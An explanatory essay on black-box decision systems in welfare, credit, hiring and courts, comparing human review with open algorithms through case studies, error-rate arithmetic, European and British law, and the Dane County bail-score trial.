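# Human review and open algorithms as alternatives to black-box decision systems

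## What makes a decision system a black box, and what the two remedies change

Courts, welfare offices, lenders, employers and hospitals use software to score or rank people, and staff then use the results to make decisions. A decision is high-stakes when it seriously affects someone's liberty, income, health, work or access to services. The people affected often cannot find out how the software produced its output, and the staff who use it may know little more. A system is a black box when the people who need to understand how it works cannot, because its workings are secret, too complex, or both. Lawmakers, researchers and campaigners have proposed two remedies. Human review gives a reviewer the power to accept or change the software's output. An open algorithm is a decision procedure whose rules, code or model outsiders can inspect.

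Decision systems do different jobs. American judges and parole boards consult scores that estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. Welfare agencies use scores to choose which claims to check, and lenders use them to grant or refuse credit. Employers use software to filter applications before anyone reads them, and health services use it to sort patients by urgency. Some of these systems contain no artificial intelligence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), covers systems that follow fixed, hand-written rules as well as those that learn from data.

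Since about 2023, organisations have also begun to use large language models to read applications and case files. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. By repeating this step, it can summarise a file, rate an applicant or draft a letter. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes a scenario in which AI at a benefits office extracts the data from an applicant's documents, checks it against other systems and drafts the decision, which an employee then validates and signs.

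### One request for an advance

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people. New claimants who cannot cover their bills before the first payment arrives can request an advance of up to the estimated amount of that payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, screens these requests for fraud before it pays. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the screening tool, describes it as a supervised machine learning classifier, which is a program fitted to past cases with known outcomes and then applied to new ones.

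The case begins as the answers on a form and whatever data the agency already holds. Mistakes here carry through every later step, and longer forms allow more of them. COMPAS, a commercial risk score widely used in American bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 entries per person. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that typing errors in those entries have sometimes determined bail decisions. She gives the number of hand-typed entries as 137 in slides on the paper. If staff mistype one entry in a hundred, the chance of an error-free survey is 0.99 to the power of 137, or about 25 per cent. Rudin also names a prisoner, Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated score.

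The software uses the data to compute a score, in this case an estimate of the risk that the request is fraudulent. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, reports that DWP has used the model since around 2022 and trained it on the department's own data about past fraudulent claims for advances. A model of this kind learns from the fraud that investigators found, and the records show any fraud they missed as an honest claim.

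DWP then sends staff the requests that score above a cut-off. An agency with a fixed number of inspectors can instead rank its files by score and work down from the top. France's national family benefits fund, Cnaf (2026), uses its score to direct inspectors to the households most likely to have received large overpayments. Inspectors also receive files by other routes, for instance when a computer check, a caseworker or an outside party finds an inconsistency.

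Small facts in the data can move a household far up such a list. According to minutes of Cnaf's ethics committee (Cnaf, 2025), reporting a downward discrepancy of €150 in at least two quarterly income declarations multiplied a household's risk of being placed in the targeted group by 2.9, although such reports are rare and mostly mistaken. The fund built a second model to improve the targeting.

An employee then reviews the flagged request. In many systems the reviewer sees the score, but according to DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025), its reviewers get no risk rating and are not told that the model produced the referral. DWP also mixes high-risk requests with requests from a control group, and says it does this to reduce human bias. If the employee declines the advance, the claimant can ask again, and DWP decides separately whether the claimant qualifies for Universal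 Credit.

The last steps are the notice to the claimant and any appeal. Regulations require DWP to give claimants certain information about its decisions. The charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG) studied how the Universal Credit system as a whole does this, and its *You reap what you code* (2023) lists inconsistent notification, inadequate reasons, poor record keeping and misreported appeal rights. Each of these problems weakens an appeal, because a claimant has to know whether to dispute a wrong entry, the score or the employee's judgement. In the advances system, an employee who does not know that a model made the referral also cannot tell the claimant that it did.

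### Counting the errors

A cut-off produces two kinds of mistake, and most arguments about these systems depend on how often each occurs. In an invented example, 100 people ask for an advance, 10 of them fraudulently, and the software flags 25.

| | Request is fraudulent | Request is honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 (true positives) | 18 (false positives) | 25 |
| Not flagged | 3 (false negatives) | 72 (true negatives) | 75 |
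| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

A "positive" is a flag, which is "true" if it was right and "false" if it was wrong. The false positive rate is the share of honest people the system flags, here 18 out of 90, or 20 per cent. The false negative rate is the share of fraudulent requests it misses, here 3 out of 10, or 30 per cent.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong, which has a different denominator. In this example, 18 of the 25 flags are wrong, or 72 per cent. An agency could truthfully report the first figure and a claimants' group the second. The gap arises because fraud is rare in the example. If half of the 100 requests were fraudulent and both error rates stayed the same, the system would flag 35 fraudulent and 10 honest requests, and only 22 per cent of its flags would be wrong.

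Overall accuracy is even less informative. The system in the table classifies 79 requests correctly, but a system that never flagged anyone would classify 90 correctly while catching no fraud.

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. A higher cut-off might flag only 9 honest claimants, halving the false positive rate to 10 per cent, but catch only 5 fraudulent requests instead of 7. The better cut-off depends on how one weighs a delayed payment to someone who cannot buy food against a loss to public funds, so setting it is a policy choice even when a technician does it.

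### Secrecy and complexity

Rudin defines a black box as a function that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to understand. The two conditions often occur together, as in a commercial language model whose developer keeps it private, but either can exist without the other.

COMPAS is Rudin's example of secrecy without complexity. Experts designed it from surveys and their own knowledge, not with a standard machine learning method. Judging by its documentation, Rudin thinks a person could understand the model if its owner published it, but the owner treats it as a trade secret. Even a simple sum can be opaque in this way. A lender might add two points for each missed payment and one for a recent change of address, refuse everyone with four points or more, and keep the rule secret. An applicant with one missed payment and a new address would have three points, and no way of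 knowing that one more missed payment would mean refusal.

An organisation that keeps its decision system secret can choose to disclose it. Cnaf had refused to disclose the source code of the model it was using, according to the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026), which is challenging the fund's scoring before France's highest administrative court. On 15 January 2026, the fund released the code of its current model. Publication let people outside the fund examine the calculation but did not change it.

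Publishing a complex system does not by itself make its decisions understandable. A neural network, the type of model behind most recent AI, passes its input through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies numbers by weights set during training, adds them up, transforms the sums and passes them on. A developer can publish every weight, but the reader will then have millions or billions of numbers, hardly any of which represents a reason that a person would recognise. Anyone with a computer can reproduce the output easily enough, but explaining why the model ranked one applicant above another is harder.

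Owning the model does not help much either. Rudin recounts how the medical researcher John Zech and colleagues noticed that their own neural network for reading X-rays was picking up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine and had nothing to do with the medical content. The researchers had access to the network's weights, but could not simply read from them what it was using.

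In a 2016 typology of opacity, the sociologist Jenna Burrell listed technical illiteracy alongside secrecy and complexity, since most people cannot read code. The French fund's source code is now public, but that does little to help a parent whose benefits are being inspected and who has never written a program, unless a journalist, a lawyer or a campaign group reads it for them. Whether a system is a black box therefore depends partly on who is looking at it, and the same model may be opaque to different degrees for an engineer, a judge and a claimant.

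### Where review and openness enter

Human review happens after the cut-off is applied, before the decision on a flagged case takes effect, and again if there is an appeal. The reviewer may override the system by deciding against its recommendation, but can correct only the cases that reach review. In the invented example, a flawless reviewer would clear all 18 honest claimants among the 25 flagged but would never see the three fraudulent requests below the cut-off. An agency that wants to count those has to check some unflagged cases too.

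Opening the algorithm acts earlier, on the choice of data, the formula and the cut-off. By itself it changes no individual outcome; somebody has to read or test the system, find a fault and get the agency to mend it. It can also supply the later steps. A notice can name the entries that raised the score, and an appeal can challenge them. Reviewers stand to gain too. COMPAS takes no account of how serious the current crime is, and judges have to combine that with the score on their own. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, and points out that with a transparent model they could see it directly. (Her own proposal goes beyond disclosure, to models simple enough to read.)

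"Human review" covers several arrangements, which writers usually sort by the person's position relative to a loop. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) instead sort them by the person's causal role. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the system produces decisions by default and the person can stop or change them. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. For example, if an employee who must approve each refusal does nothing, no refusal goes out, but if the employee only has an hour to veto it and does nothing, the refusal goes out.

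Baum and Laux deliberately set a minimal test for having a human in the loop. Anyone whose signature is required meets it, even if they sign routinely. Baum and Laux treat whether that person has the capacity, information and authority to make the position effective as a separate question. Other definitions require more. *Key terms*, an Australian government glossary, defines the human in the loop as someone who reviews inputs and outputs and makes the final decision.

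In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) use "human over the loop" for someone who sets the system's objectives and reviews its aggregate performance. This person does not handle individual cases. datos.gob.es calls much the same role "human in command". An official who approves the advances model for use, sets its cut-off and reviews the error rates every quarter would be over the loop. Baum and Laux classify this kind of advance limit-setting as "on the loop", so usage varies somewhat between authors.

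One organisation can use all three arrangements at once, and the right label depends on where one draws the boundary of the decision, as Baum and Laux also stress. The DWP employee is in the loop if the decision is the refusal of an advance, but if it is the choice of whose request to hold up for a check, the model makes it before any employee sees the case. The boundary has legal weight in Europe, where the EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA*, a case about a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

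## What counts as human review of a decision

Lawmakers and agencies often promise that a person will take part in a decision without saying what that person is supposed to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes nine possible roles and points out that nobody can tell whether adding a person has improved the system without knowing which role was intended. Some roles have little to do with accuracy. A regulator may want someone there to slow the process down, preserve a job, or take over if the software breaks.

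### What a reviewer is for

The most familiar job of a human reviewer is correcting errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. Without any employee's involvement, it flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked, charged claimants with fraud if they did not answer, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found an error rate of 93 per cent. Where a reviewer took part, 44 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap only roughly indicates how much the reviewers helped. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

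Unusual cases need a different kind of correction, because the software may be right about most people but wrong about a particular person. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions should adjust the estimate. But if reviewers adjust the result in every case, the system no longer treats like cases alike, which was one of the reasons for having it.

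A reviewer can also hear from the person affected and give reasons for the decision. Some writers hold that a decision by software alone reduces a person to a data record, and that having a human decide is inherently more respectful. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version easier to accept, in which the reviewer matters because they can listen to the person's account and let that person contest the decision. They also cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, and warn that a human presence could make a decision look more legitimate even if the reasons given are inaccurate. For example, a benefits officer who cannot find out why a model flagged a claim can still write a plausible explanation.

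The last of the reviewer's main jobs is to carry responsibility, and the reviewer may need protection in this role. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. Crootof and colleagues report that the captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards, and that the notice showing which station had the steering was too small for either helmsman to spot the mix-up. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody who developed or deployed the system faced any known consequences. EDPS uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine in this way. An employee who signs refusals without any real means of questioning them is in much the same position.

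### The conditions for doing it

EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024). The system must offer a way to intervene, and the reviewer must have the relevant information, the power to override, and intentions that fit the role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the information condition into three parts. The relevant facts must be available in time, and the reviewer must notice them and interpret them correctly. For example, if a model flags a claim because two income figures disagree, the payslip that explains the difference must be in the file, and the officer must open it and know that employers sometimes pay a month late. A reviewer who sees only a name and a score has little basis for judging whether the flag is correct.

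All of that takes time, which employers tend to limit. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices and had the power and, in theory, the understanding to override them. But EDPS reports that many processed the notices without a proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number issued.

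A competent reviewer knows both the subject and how the system tends to fail. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers cases the system got wrong. Police and judges in the Basque Country use a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner. They reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its output, so some followed the score without assessing it.

Reviewers may have formal authority to override a system but be unable to use it freely in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used a program that sorted job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Client advisers could override the category. According to EDPS, they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Even without such orders, a cautious employee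 may expect more blame for overriding a good recommendation than for accepting a bad one. EDPS therefore says reviewers must be able to override the system without fearing open or tacit consequences from their employer.

The rate at which reviewers agree with a system does not by itself show whether these conditions have failed. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The officers may have been rubber-stamping. But if a system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, a flawless reviewer will also agree with it 95 per cent of the time, and so will someone who overrides one case in twenty at random. Telling these reviewers apart requires separate agreement rates for the cases the system got right and the cases it got wrong.

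### When review reduces errors

Take a system that gives yes-or-no outputs, such as "pay" or "refuse", and errs in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *h* of the errors and spoils a share *f* of the correct outputs. The error rate after review is then

*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the errors that the reviewer missed and the second is the errors that the reviewer made. This total is lower than *e* only if

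*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

For example, suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 per cent of the errors but makes 5 per cent of the correct outputs wrong. The reviewer therefore corrects 20 of the 50 errors and adds about 47 new ones. Review raises the number of errors from 50 to about 77, even though the reviewer leaves 95 per cent of the correct outputs alone.

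This reviewer does more harm than good because the system produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one. With *f* at 5 per cent, the reviewer would have to catch more than 95 per cent of the errors to be useful. With *h* at 40 per cent, they could spoil at most 2.1 per cent of the correct outputs. The same reviewer would be useful with a worse system, provided that *e* > *f* / (*h* + *f*), which here comes to 11 per cent. If the system erred in 20 per cent of 1,000 cases, the reviewer would correct 80 errors and create 40. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noticed a related irony, which EDPS quotes, that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine.

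The relevant *e* is the error rate among the cases the reviewer sees, which can differ greatly from the error rate of the whole system. In the invented example of 100 requests for an advance, the software misclassified 21 requests, but 18 of its 25 flags were wrong. A reviewer who handles only flagged requests therefore works with an *e* of 72 per cent. With the same *h* and *f* as before, they would clear about seven honest claimants and wrongly release, on average, less than half a fraudulent request. Checking fraud flags is therefore a much more promising use of people than checking every output of an accurate system. Michigan's 93 per cent error rate meant that its reviewers had many errors to correct.

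The condition also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the 20 errors that reviewers corrected were refusals that would have left families without food, and the 47.5 they created were small overpayments. Review would be worthwhile if one wrongful refusal mattered more than about 2.4 times as much as one overpayment. An agency has to choose this ratio before it can say whether its reviewers help.

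*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing *h* and *f* with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise. The reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each output and overrides it when the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Two separate things then determine *h* and *f*: sensitivity, which is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and response bias, which is how much evidence they want before overriding.

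In the standard version of the model, suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width for wrong and for correct outputs, and sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves:

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For the reviewer above, *z*(0.40) is −0.25 and *z*(0.05) is −1.64, so *d′* is about 1.4. The table shows what happens to the 1,000 cases if this reviewer becomes more reluctant to override, or if a reviewer can tell the cases apart better.

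| | *h* | *f* | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | – | – | – | 50 |
| Original reviewer (*d′* = 1.4) | 40% | 5% | 20 | 47.5 | 77.5 |
| Same sensitivity, higher threshold | 12% | 0.5% | 6 | 4.8 | 48.8 |
| Better sensitivity (*d′* = 2.5) | 57% | 1% | 28.5 | 9.5 | 31 |

Telling the original reviewer to override only when they are very sure stops the damage, but even the best threshold would remove a net of fewer than two errors per 1,000 cases. A real gain requires higher sensitivity, which the payslip in the file, the extra ten minutes and the training are meant to provide. Pressure from managers, as in Poland, mainly affects the threshold, and the software may too. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that a recommendation changes how much evidence people consider sufficient.

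Not all researchers label these rates the same way. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls accepting correct advice a "hit" and accepting incorrect advice a "false alarm", and counts only cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI. Suppose the original reviewer at first disagrees with 60 per cent of the wrong outputs but then accepts a third of those, and at first disagrees with 10 per cent of the correct outputs but then accepts half of those. That again gives *h* = 40 per cent and *f* = 5 per cent, but under the paper's definitions the hit rate is 50 per cent and the false alarm rate is 33 per cent.

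An agency can measure *h* by planting errors. Airport security does something similar with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they caught them. EDPS recommends it to keep reviewers alert, but the record of catches also gives an estimate of *h*. Estimating *f* takes more work because someone has to re-examine the overridden cases to establish which outputs were correct.

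### Why a ranking is harder to oversee

The arithmetic so far assumes that the reviewer sees every case and that an override settles the case. Neither assumption is true when software ranks people for a limited number of places.

Imagine an employer with 1,000 applicants and 50 interview slots. Software ranks everyone and passes the top 50 to a recruiter. If only 30 of the 50 strongest applicants are on this list and the other 20 are scattered below it, the software has made 40 mistakes, wrongly including 20 people and wrongly excluding 20. A perfect recruiter would reject the 20 weaker candidates on the list but could not rescue the 20 strong ones below it, because the recruiter never sees their files. For those applicants *h* is zero, however good the recruiter is. If the recruiter refills the empty slots with the people ranked 51 to 70, the software's ranking determines who gets those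 slots too.

If the software gave yes-or-no advice on each of the 1,000 files, the recruiter could catch all 40 mistakes. But the recruiter would have to read 950 more files, which would take 79 hours at five minutes each, and employers usually buy the software to save that time.

An applicant's rank also depends on the other applicants. A recruiter can tell from one file whether an applicant is qualified, but not whether that applicant belongs in 50th place or 51st. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) models this formally for public services such as housing for homeless people. In the model, an agency has a fixed number of places and serves ranked groups in order. Everyone in the groups above the cut-off gets a place, no one in the groups below it does, and the group at the cut-off shares the remaining places.

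In the recruiter's case, suppose 40 applicants are clearly above the cut-off and 30 tie for the remaining ten interviews. Each of the 30 then has a one in three chance of an interview. If the recruiter moves someone up from further down the list, nine interviews are left and the chance falls to 30 per cent. In general, if *n* people tie at the cut-off, each person added above it lowers their individual chances by 1/*n*. Overriding a ranking therefore reduces the chances of people whose files the reviewer may not have opened, whereas overriding yes-or-no advice on an ordinary benefit claim changes only one person's result.

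Scarcity makes both problems worse. With ten interviews instead of 50, the recruiter would see one applicant in a hundred. Moon and Guha show that the relative gap between two groups' chances can grow without limit as places become scarcer. If most applicants from one group score just below the cutoff, the recruiter will see few of them, and the shortlist won't show whether the rest were weak or badly scored.

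Reading a random sample of the rejected files helps a little. Fifty files drawn from the 950 would contain, on average, about one of the 20 strong applicants. Over several rounds of hiring, the employer could use these samples to estimate how many good people the software misses, but this wouldn't help the other 19 in this round. EDPS raises a similar objection to sampling in general, because it usually happens after the decision has taken effect and doesn't protect people outside the sample. EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

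### What the law accepts as review

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses what counts as human review through the word "solely". Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that this right operates as a general prohibition. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

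Review can therefore happen by default before the decision or on request afterwards. People who request a review have probably identified many of the system's mistakes, which raises *e* in the error condition and makes the reviewer's time more productive. However, mistakes affecting people who do not ask for a review stay uncorrected.

The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer. On a narrow reading, the reviewer's signature takes the decision outside the article, and Levitina points out that the organisation might then not tell people that software was involved. European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in guidelines of 2017. For a review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider information other than the automated result. These requirements overlap with the EDPS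 conditions, though the guidelines leave it to the organisation to show that it has met them.

The *SCHUFA* case, CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), closed another loophole. A lender refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it gave her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret and said that its business partners made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that this could leave her unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would escape the duty to explain because it did not make the decision, and the lender could not explain a score when it did not know how it was calculated.

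The Court of Justice's ruling that a score can itself be an automated decision applies where the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract, in the wording given by Michalsons, a law firm. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court noted that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. A clerk at the bank who approves every refusal thus does not take the score outside Article 22. The ruling's wording gives no figure for "strongly", so it is harder to say what follows if the bank departs from the score in, say, one case in five. The Court sent the case back to Wiesbaden to determine whether German law contains a valid exception, as the National Law Review reports. (A later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, concerned what explanation the person can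 then demand.)

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring, credit and public benefits, whether or not a person takes the final decision. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Organisations using the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties are not yet binding, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

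Britain has loosened the GDPR rule it inherited. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and the organisation must consider how far profiling produced the result. The Act permits most such decisions instead of prohibiting them, if people receive information about the decision and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A California law of September 2026 deals with firing decisions made by AI alone. Any rule of that kind has to define how much a manager must do before a decision no longer counts as made by AI alone.

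In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also say that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. If the change is adopted, lenders could rely on the contract exception more easily, and more applicants would get human review only if they asked for it.

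These European and British rules depend on whether a reviewer is present, qualified and able to change the result. An organisation could satisfy them with the reviewer who raised the number of errors from 50 to 77. Levitina argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of how well human control works. Levitina also argues that the impact assessments the GDPR already requires for automated decisions should cover the reviewers and their performance. An organisation that did this would have to measure its reviewers' *h* and *f*.

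## What people do with algorithmic advice

A reviewer can accept wrong advice, which is called automation bias when it comes from too little checking, or reject good advice, which is called under-use. Researchers have looked for both errors in courts, child-welfare offices and online experiments. The first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. At an arrested person's first hearing there, a judge chooses between a signature bond, which is a written promise to return for trial, and cash bail, which the person must deposit before leaving jail.

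### A randomised trial in a bail court

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court gave the judge the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in about half of these hearings. The PSA uses a person's age and criminal record to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for either a signature bond or cash bail.

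In the randomised trial reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge received a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the record behind them only for even-numbered cases. Prosecutors could not see which number was coming next, so they could not steer a case into either group. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job, family and ties to the area.

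Every case has a PSA, so researchers can compare the judge's decisions with the recommendation even where the judge never saw it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for 1,891 first arrests. The 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the counts.

| | PSA withheld (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
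| Judge and PSA both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge and PSA both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge chose a signature bond, PSA cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail, PSA a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

When the judge had not seen the PSA, the judge's decisions agreed with it in about 70 per cent of cases. Showing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, so agreement is a poor measure of influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, that judges who received the PSA followed it 70 per cent of the time, but in these counts that figure is for cases where the judge had not seen it.

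When the PSA and the judge disagreed, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher. The judge required cash bail about equally often with the PSA (25.6 per cent of cases) and without it (25.2 per cent), so if the PSA affected the judge's decisions, it mainly changed which defendants had to pay bail rather than how many.

It is harder to establish whether those changes were improvements. Cash bail was unnecessary if the person would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, but nobody can observe what someone would have done under a decision the judge did not make. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision-maker's choices determine which outcomes are recorded. Lenders face it too, since they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

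Randomisation avoids the problem for one comparison. A case number is unrelated to how a person behaves, so both groups should contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Each of these people either gets a signature bond, and the records then show no new crime, or gets cash bail unnecessarily. If the share who get a signature bond and commit no new crime is one percentage point higher in one group, the share who get unnecessary cash bail must be one point lower. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference in unnecessary cash bail between the groups without knowing the rate in either.

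Imai and colleagues tabulate a slightly earlier version of the data, in which the judge gave signature bonds to 705 people in each group. Without the PSA, 211 of them went on to new criminal activity and 494 did not, compared with 202 and 503 with it. As a share of all cases, releases followed by a new crime fell from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent. Releases without one rose from 52.4 to 53.1 per cent, so unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by about 0.7 points. Together, the two changes amount to just under two percentage points fewer mistakes, but with groups of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of roughly seven points either way.

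Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics of each case and found no significant change in the misclassification rate, overall or among men, women, white or non-white people. They call their estimates relatively precise. The trial makes a large improvement in this court unlikely, but it could have missed a gain of two or three percentage points. The results are interim and cover about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled. Even showing the PSA only where it seemed to help, mostly in cases with high scores on every risk, would have cut the misclassification rate by one percentage point.

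The court never let the PSA decide alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have done. They knew what people did after the judge released them on a signature bond, but where the judge required cash bail, they had to allow for every possibility of what the person would have done on a signature bond. Even so, the PSA alone would have imposed clearly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, while the difference in releases followed by a new crime was not significant. The judge did better overall if one unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio the comparison is inconclusive, and the PSA did not do better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. They also gave the same inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it too was harsher than the judge.

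In Dane County, the judge's overrides spared people unnecessary bail that would have resulted from following the PSA's recommendations, but the PSA made no measurable difference to the judge's accuracy. Requiring a person to check the PSA would have done some good, though a court that had never adopted the PSA would apparently have done about as well.

### Why judges depart from recommendations

The effect is similarly small in other courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing so far, and find no sign that judges rely on them too heavily. They did not search the literature systematically, and most of their evidence is American. Their review includes a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending. More than half of the 22 studies had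 a serious risk of bias.

Algorithmic advice can change decisions without improving results. In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing, to help courts keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response, but found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. One possible reason is that judges were more likely to reject advice to be lenient. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, an article on immigration detention, they rejected 57 per cent of the recommendations to divert an offender from prison and 27 per cent of the recommendations against it. A simulation by Stevenson and Doleac suggests that judges who always followed the advice would have imprisoned fewer people for shorter terms, with slightly more reoffending.

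These overrides were not necessarily mistakes. The score predicts reoffending, but a judge must also consider deterrence and what punishment the crime deserves. A defendant's youth, for instance, may raise their risk and still be a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac read the pattern as a sign that judges had other objectives. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a pattern that is harder to defend, in which race also predicted departures from the advice, with longer sentences for Black defendants.

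Bail judges have a narrower task, which makes their overrides easier to assess. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent, about six of the 62 judges, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The researchers found from case reports that the better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct.

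The Dane County result looks surprisingly favourable to human judgement by comparison, but the two studies emphasise different mistakes. Angelova and colleagues measure misconduct among the people judges release, while the Dane County judge's advantage is in avoiding unnecessary cash bail. A lenient judge could avoid unnecessary bail and still see more misconduct among the people released.

A 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, helps explain why many overrides fail. It found that bail judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. In simulations, a model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did, presumably because it applied their general policy more consistently.

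A policy change in Kentucky allows the effect of a recommendation to be separated from the effect of information. Judges there already saw a risk prediction for each defendant. In June 2011 they also began to receive a recommendation against money bail for anyone who scored below a cut-off, while the predictions stayed the same. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) compares decisions above and below the cut-off, before and after the change. The recommendation raised the share of lower-risk defendants who avoided money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about half. Another version of Albright's abstract gives the effect as 30 to 40 per cent for cases near the cut-off. In signal detection terms, the recommendation moved the judges' threshold without giving them a new way to distinguish between defendants.

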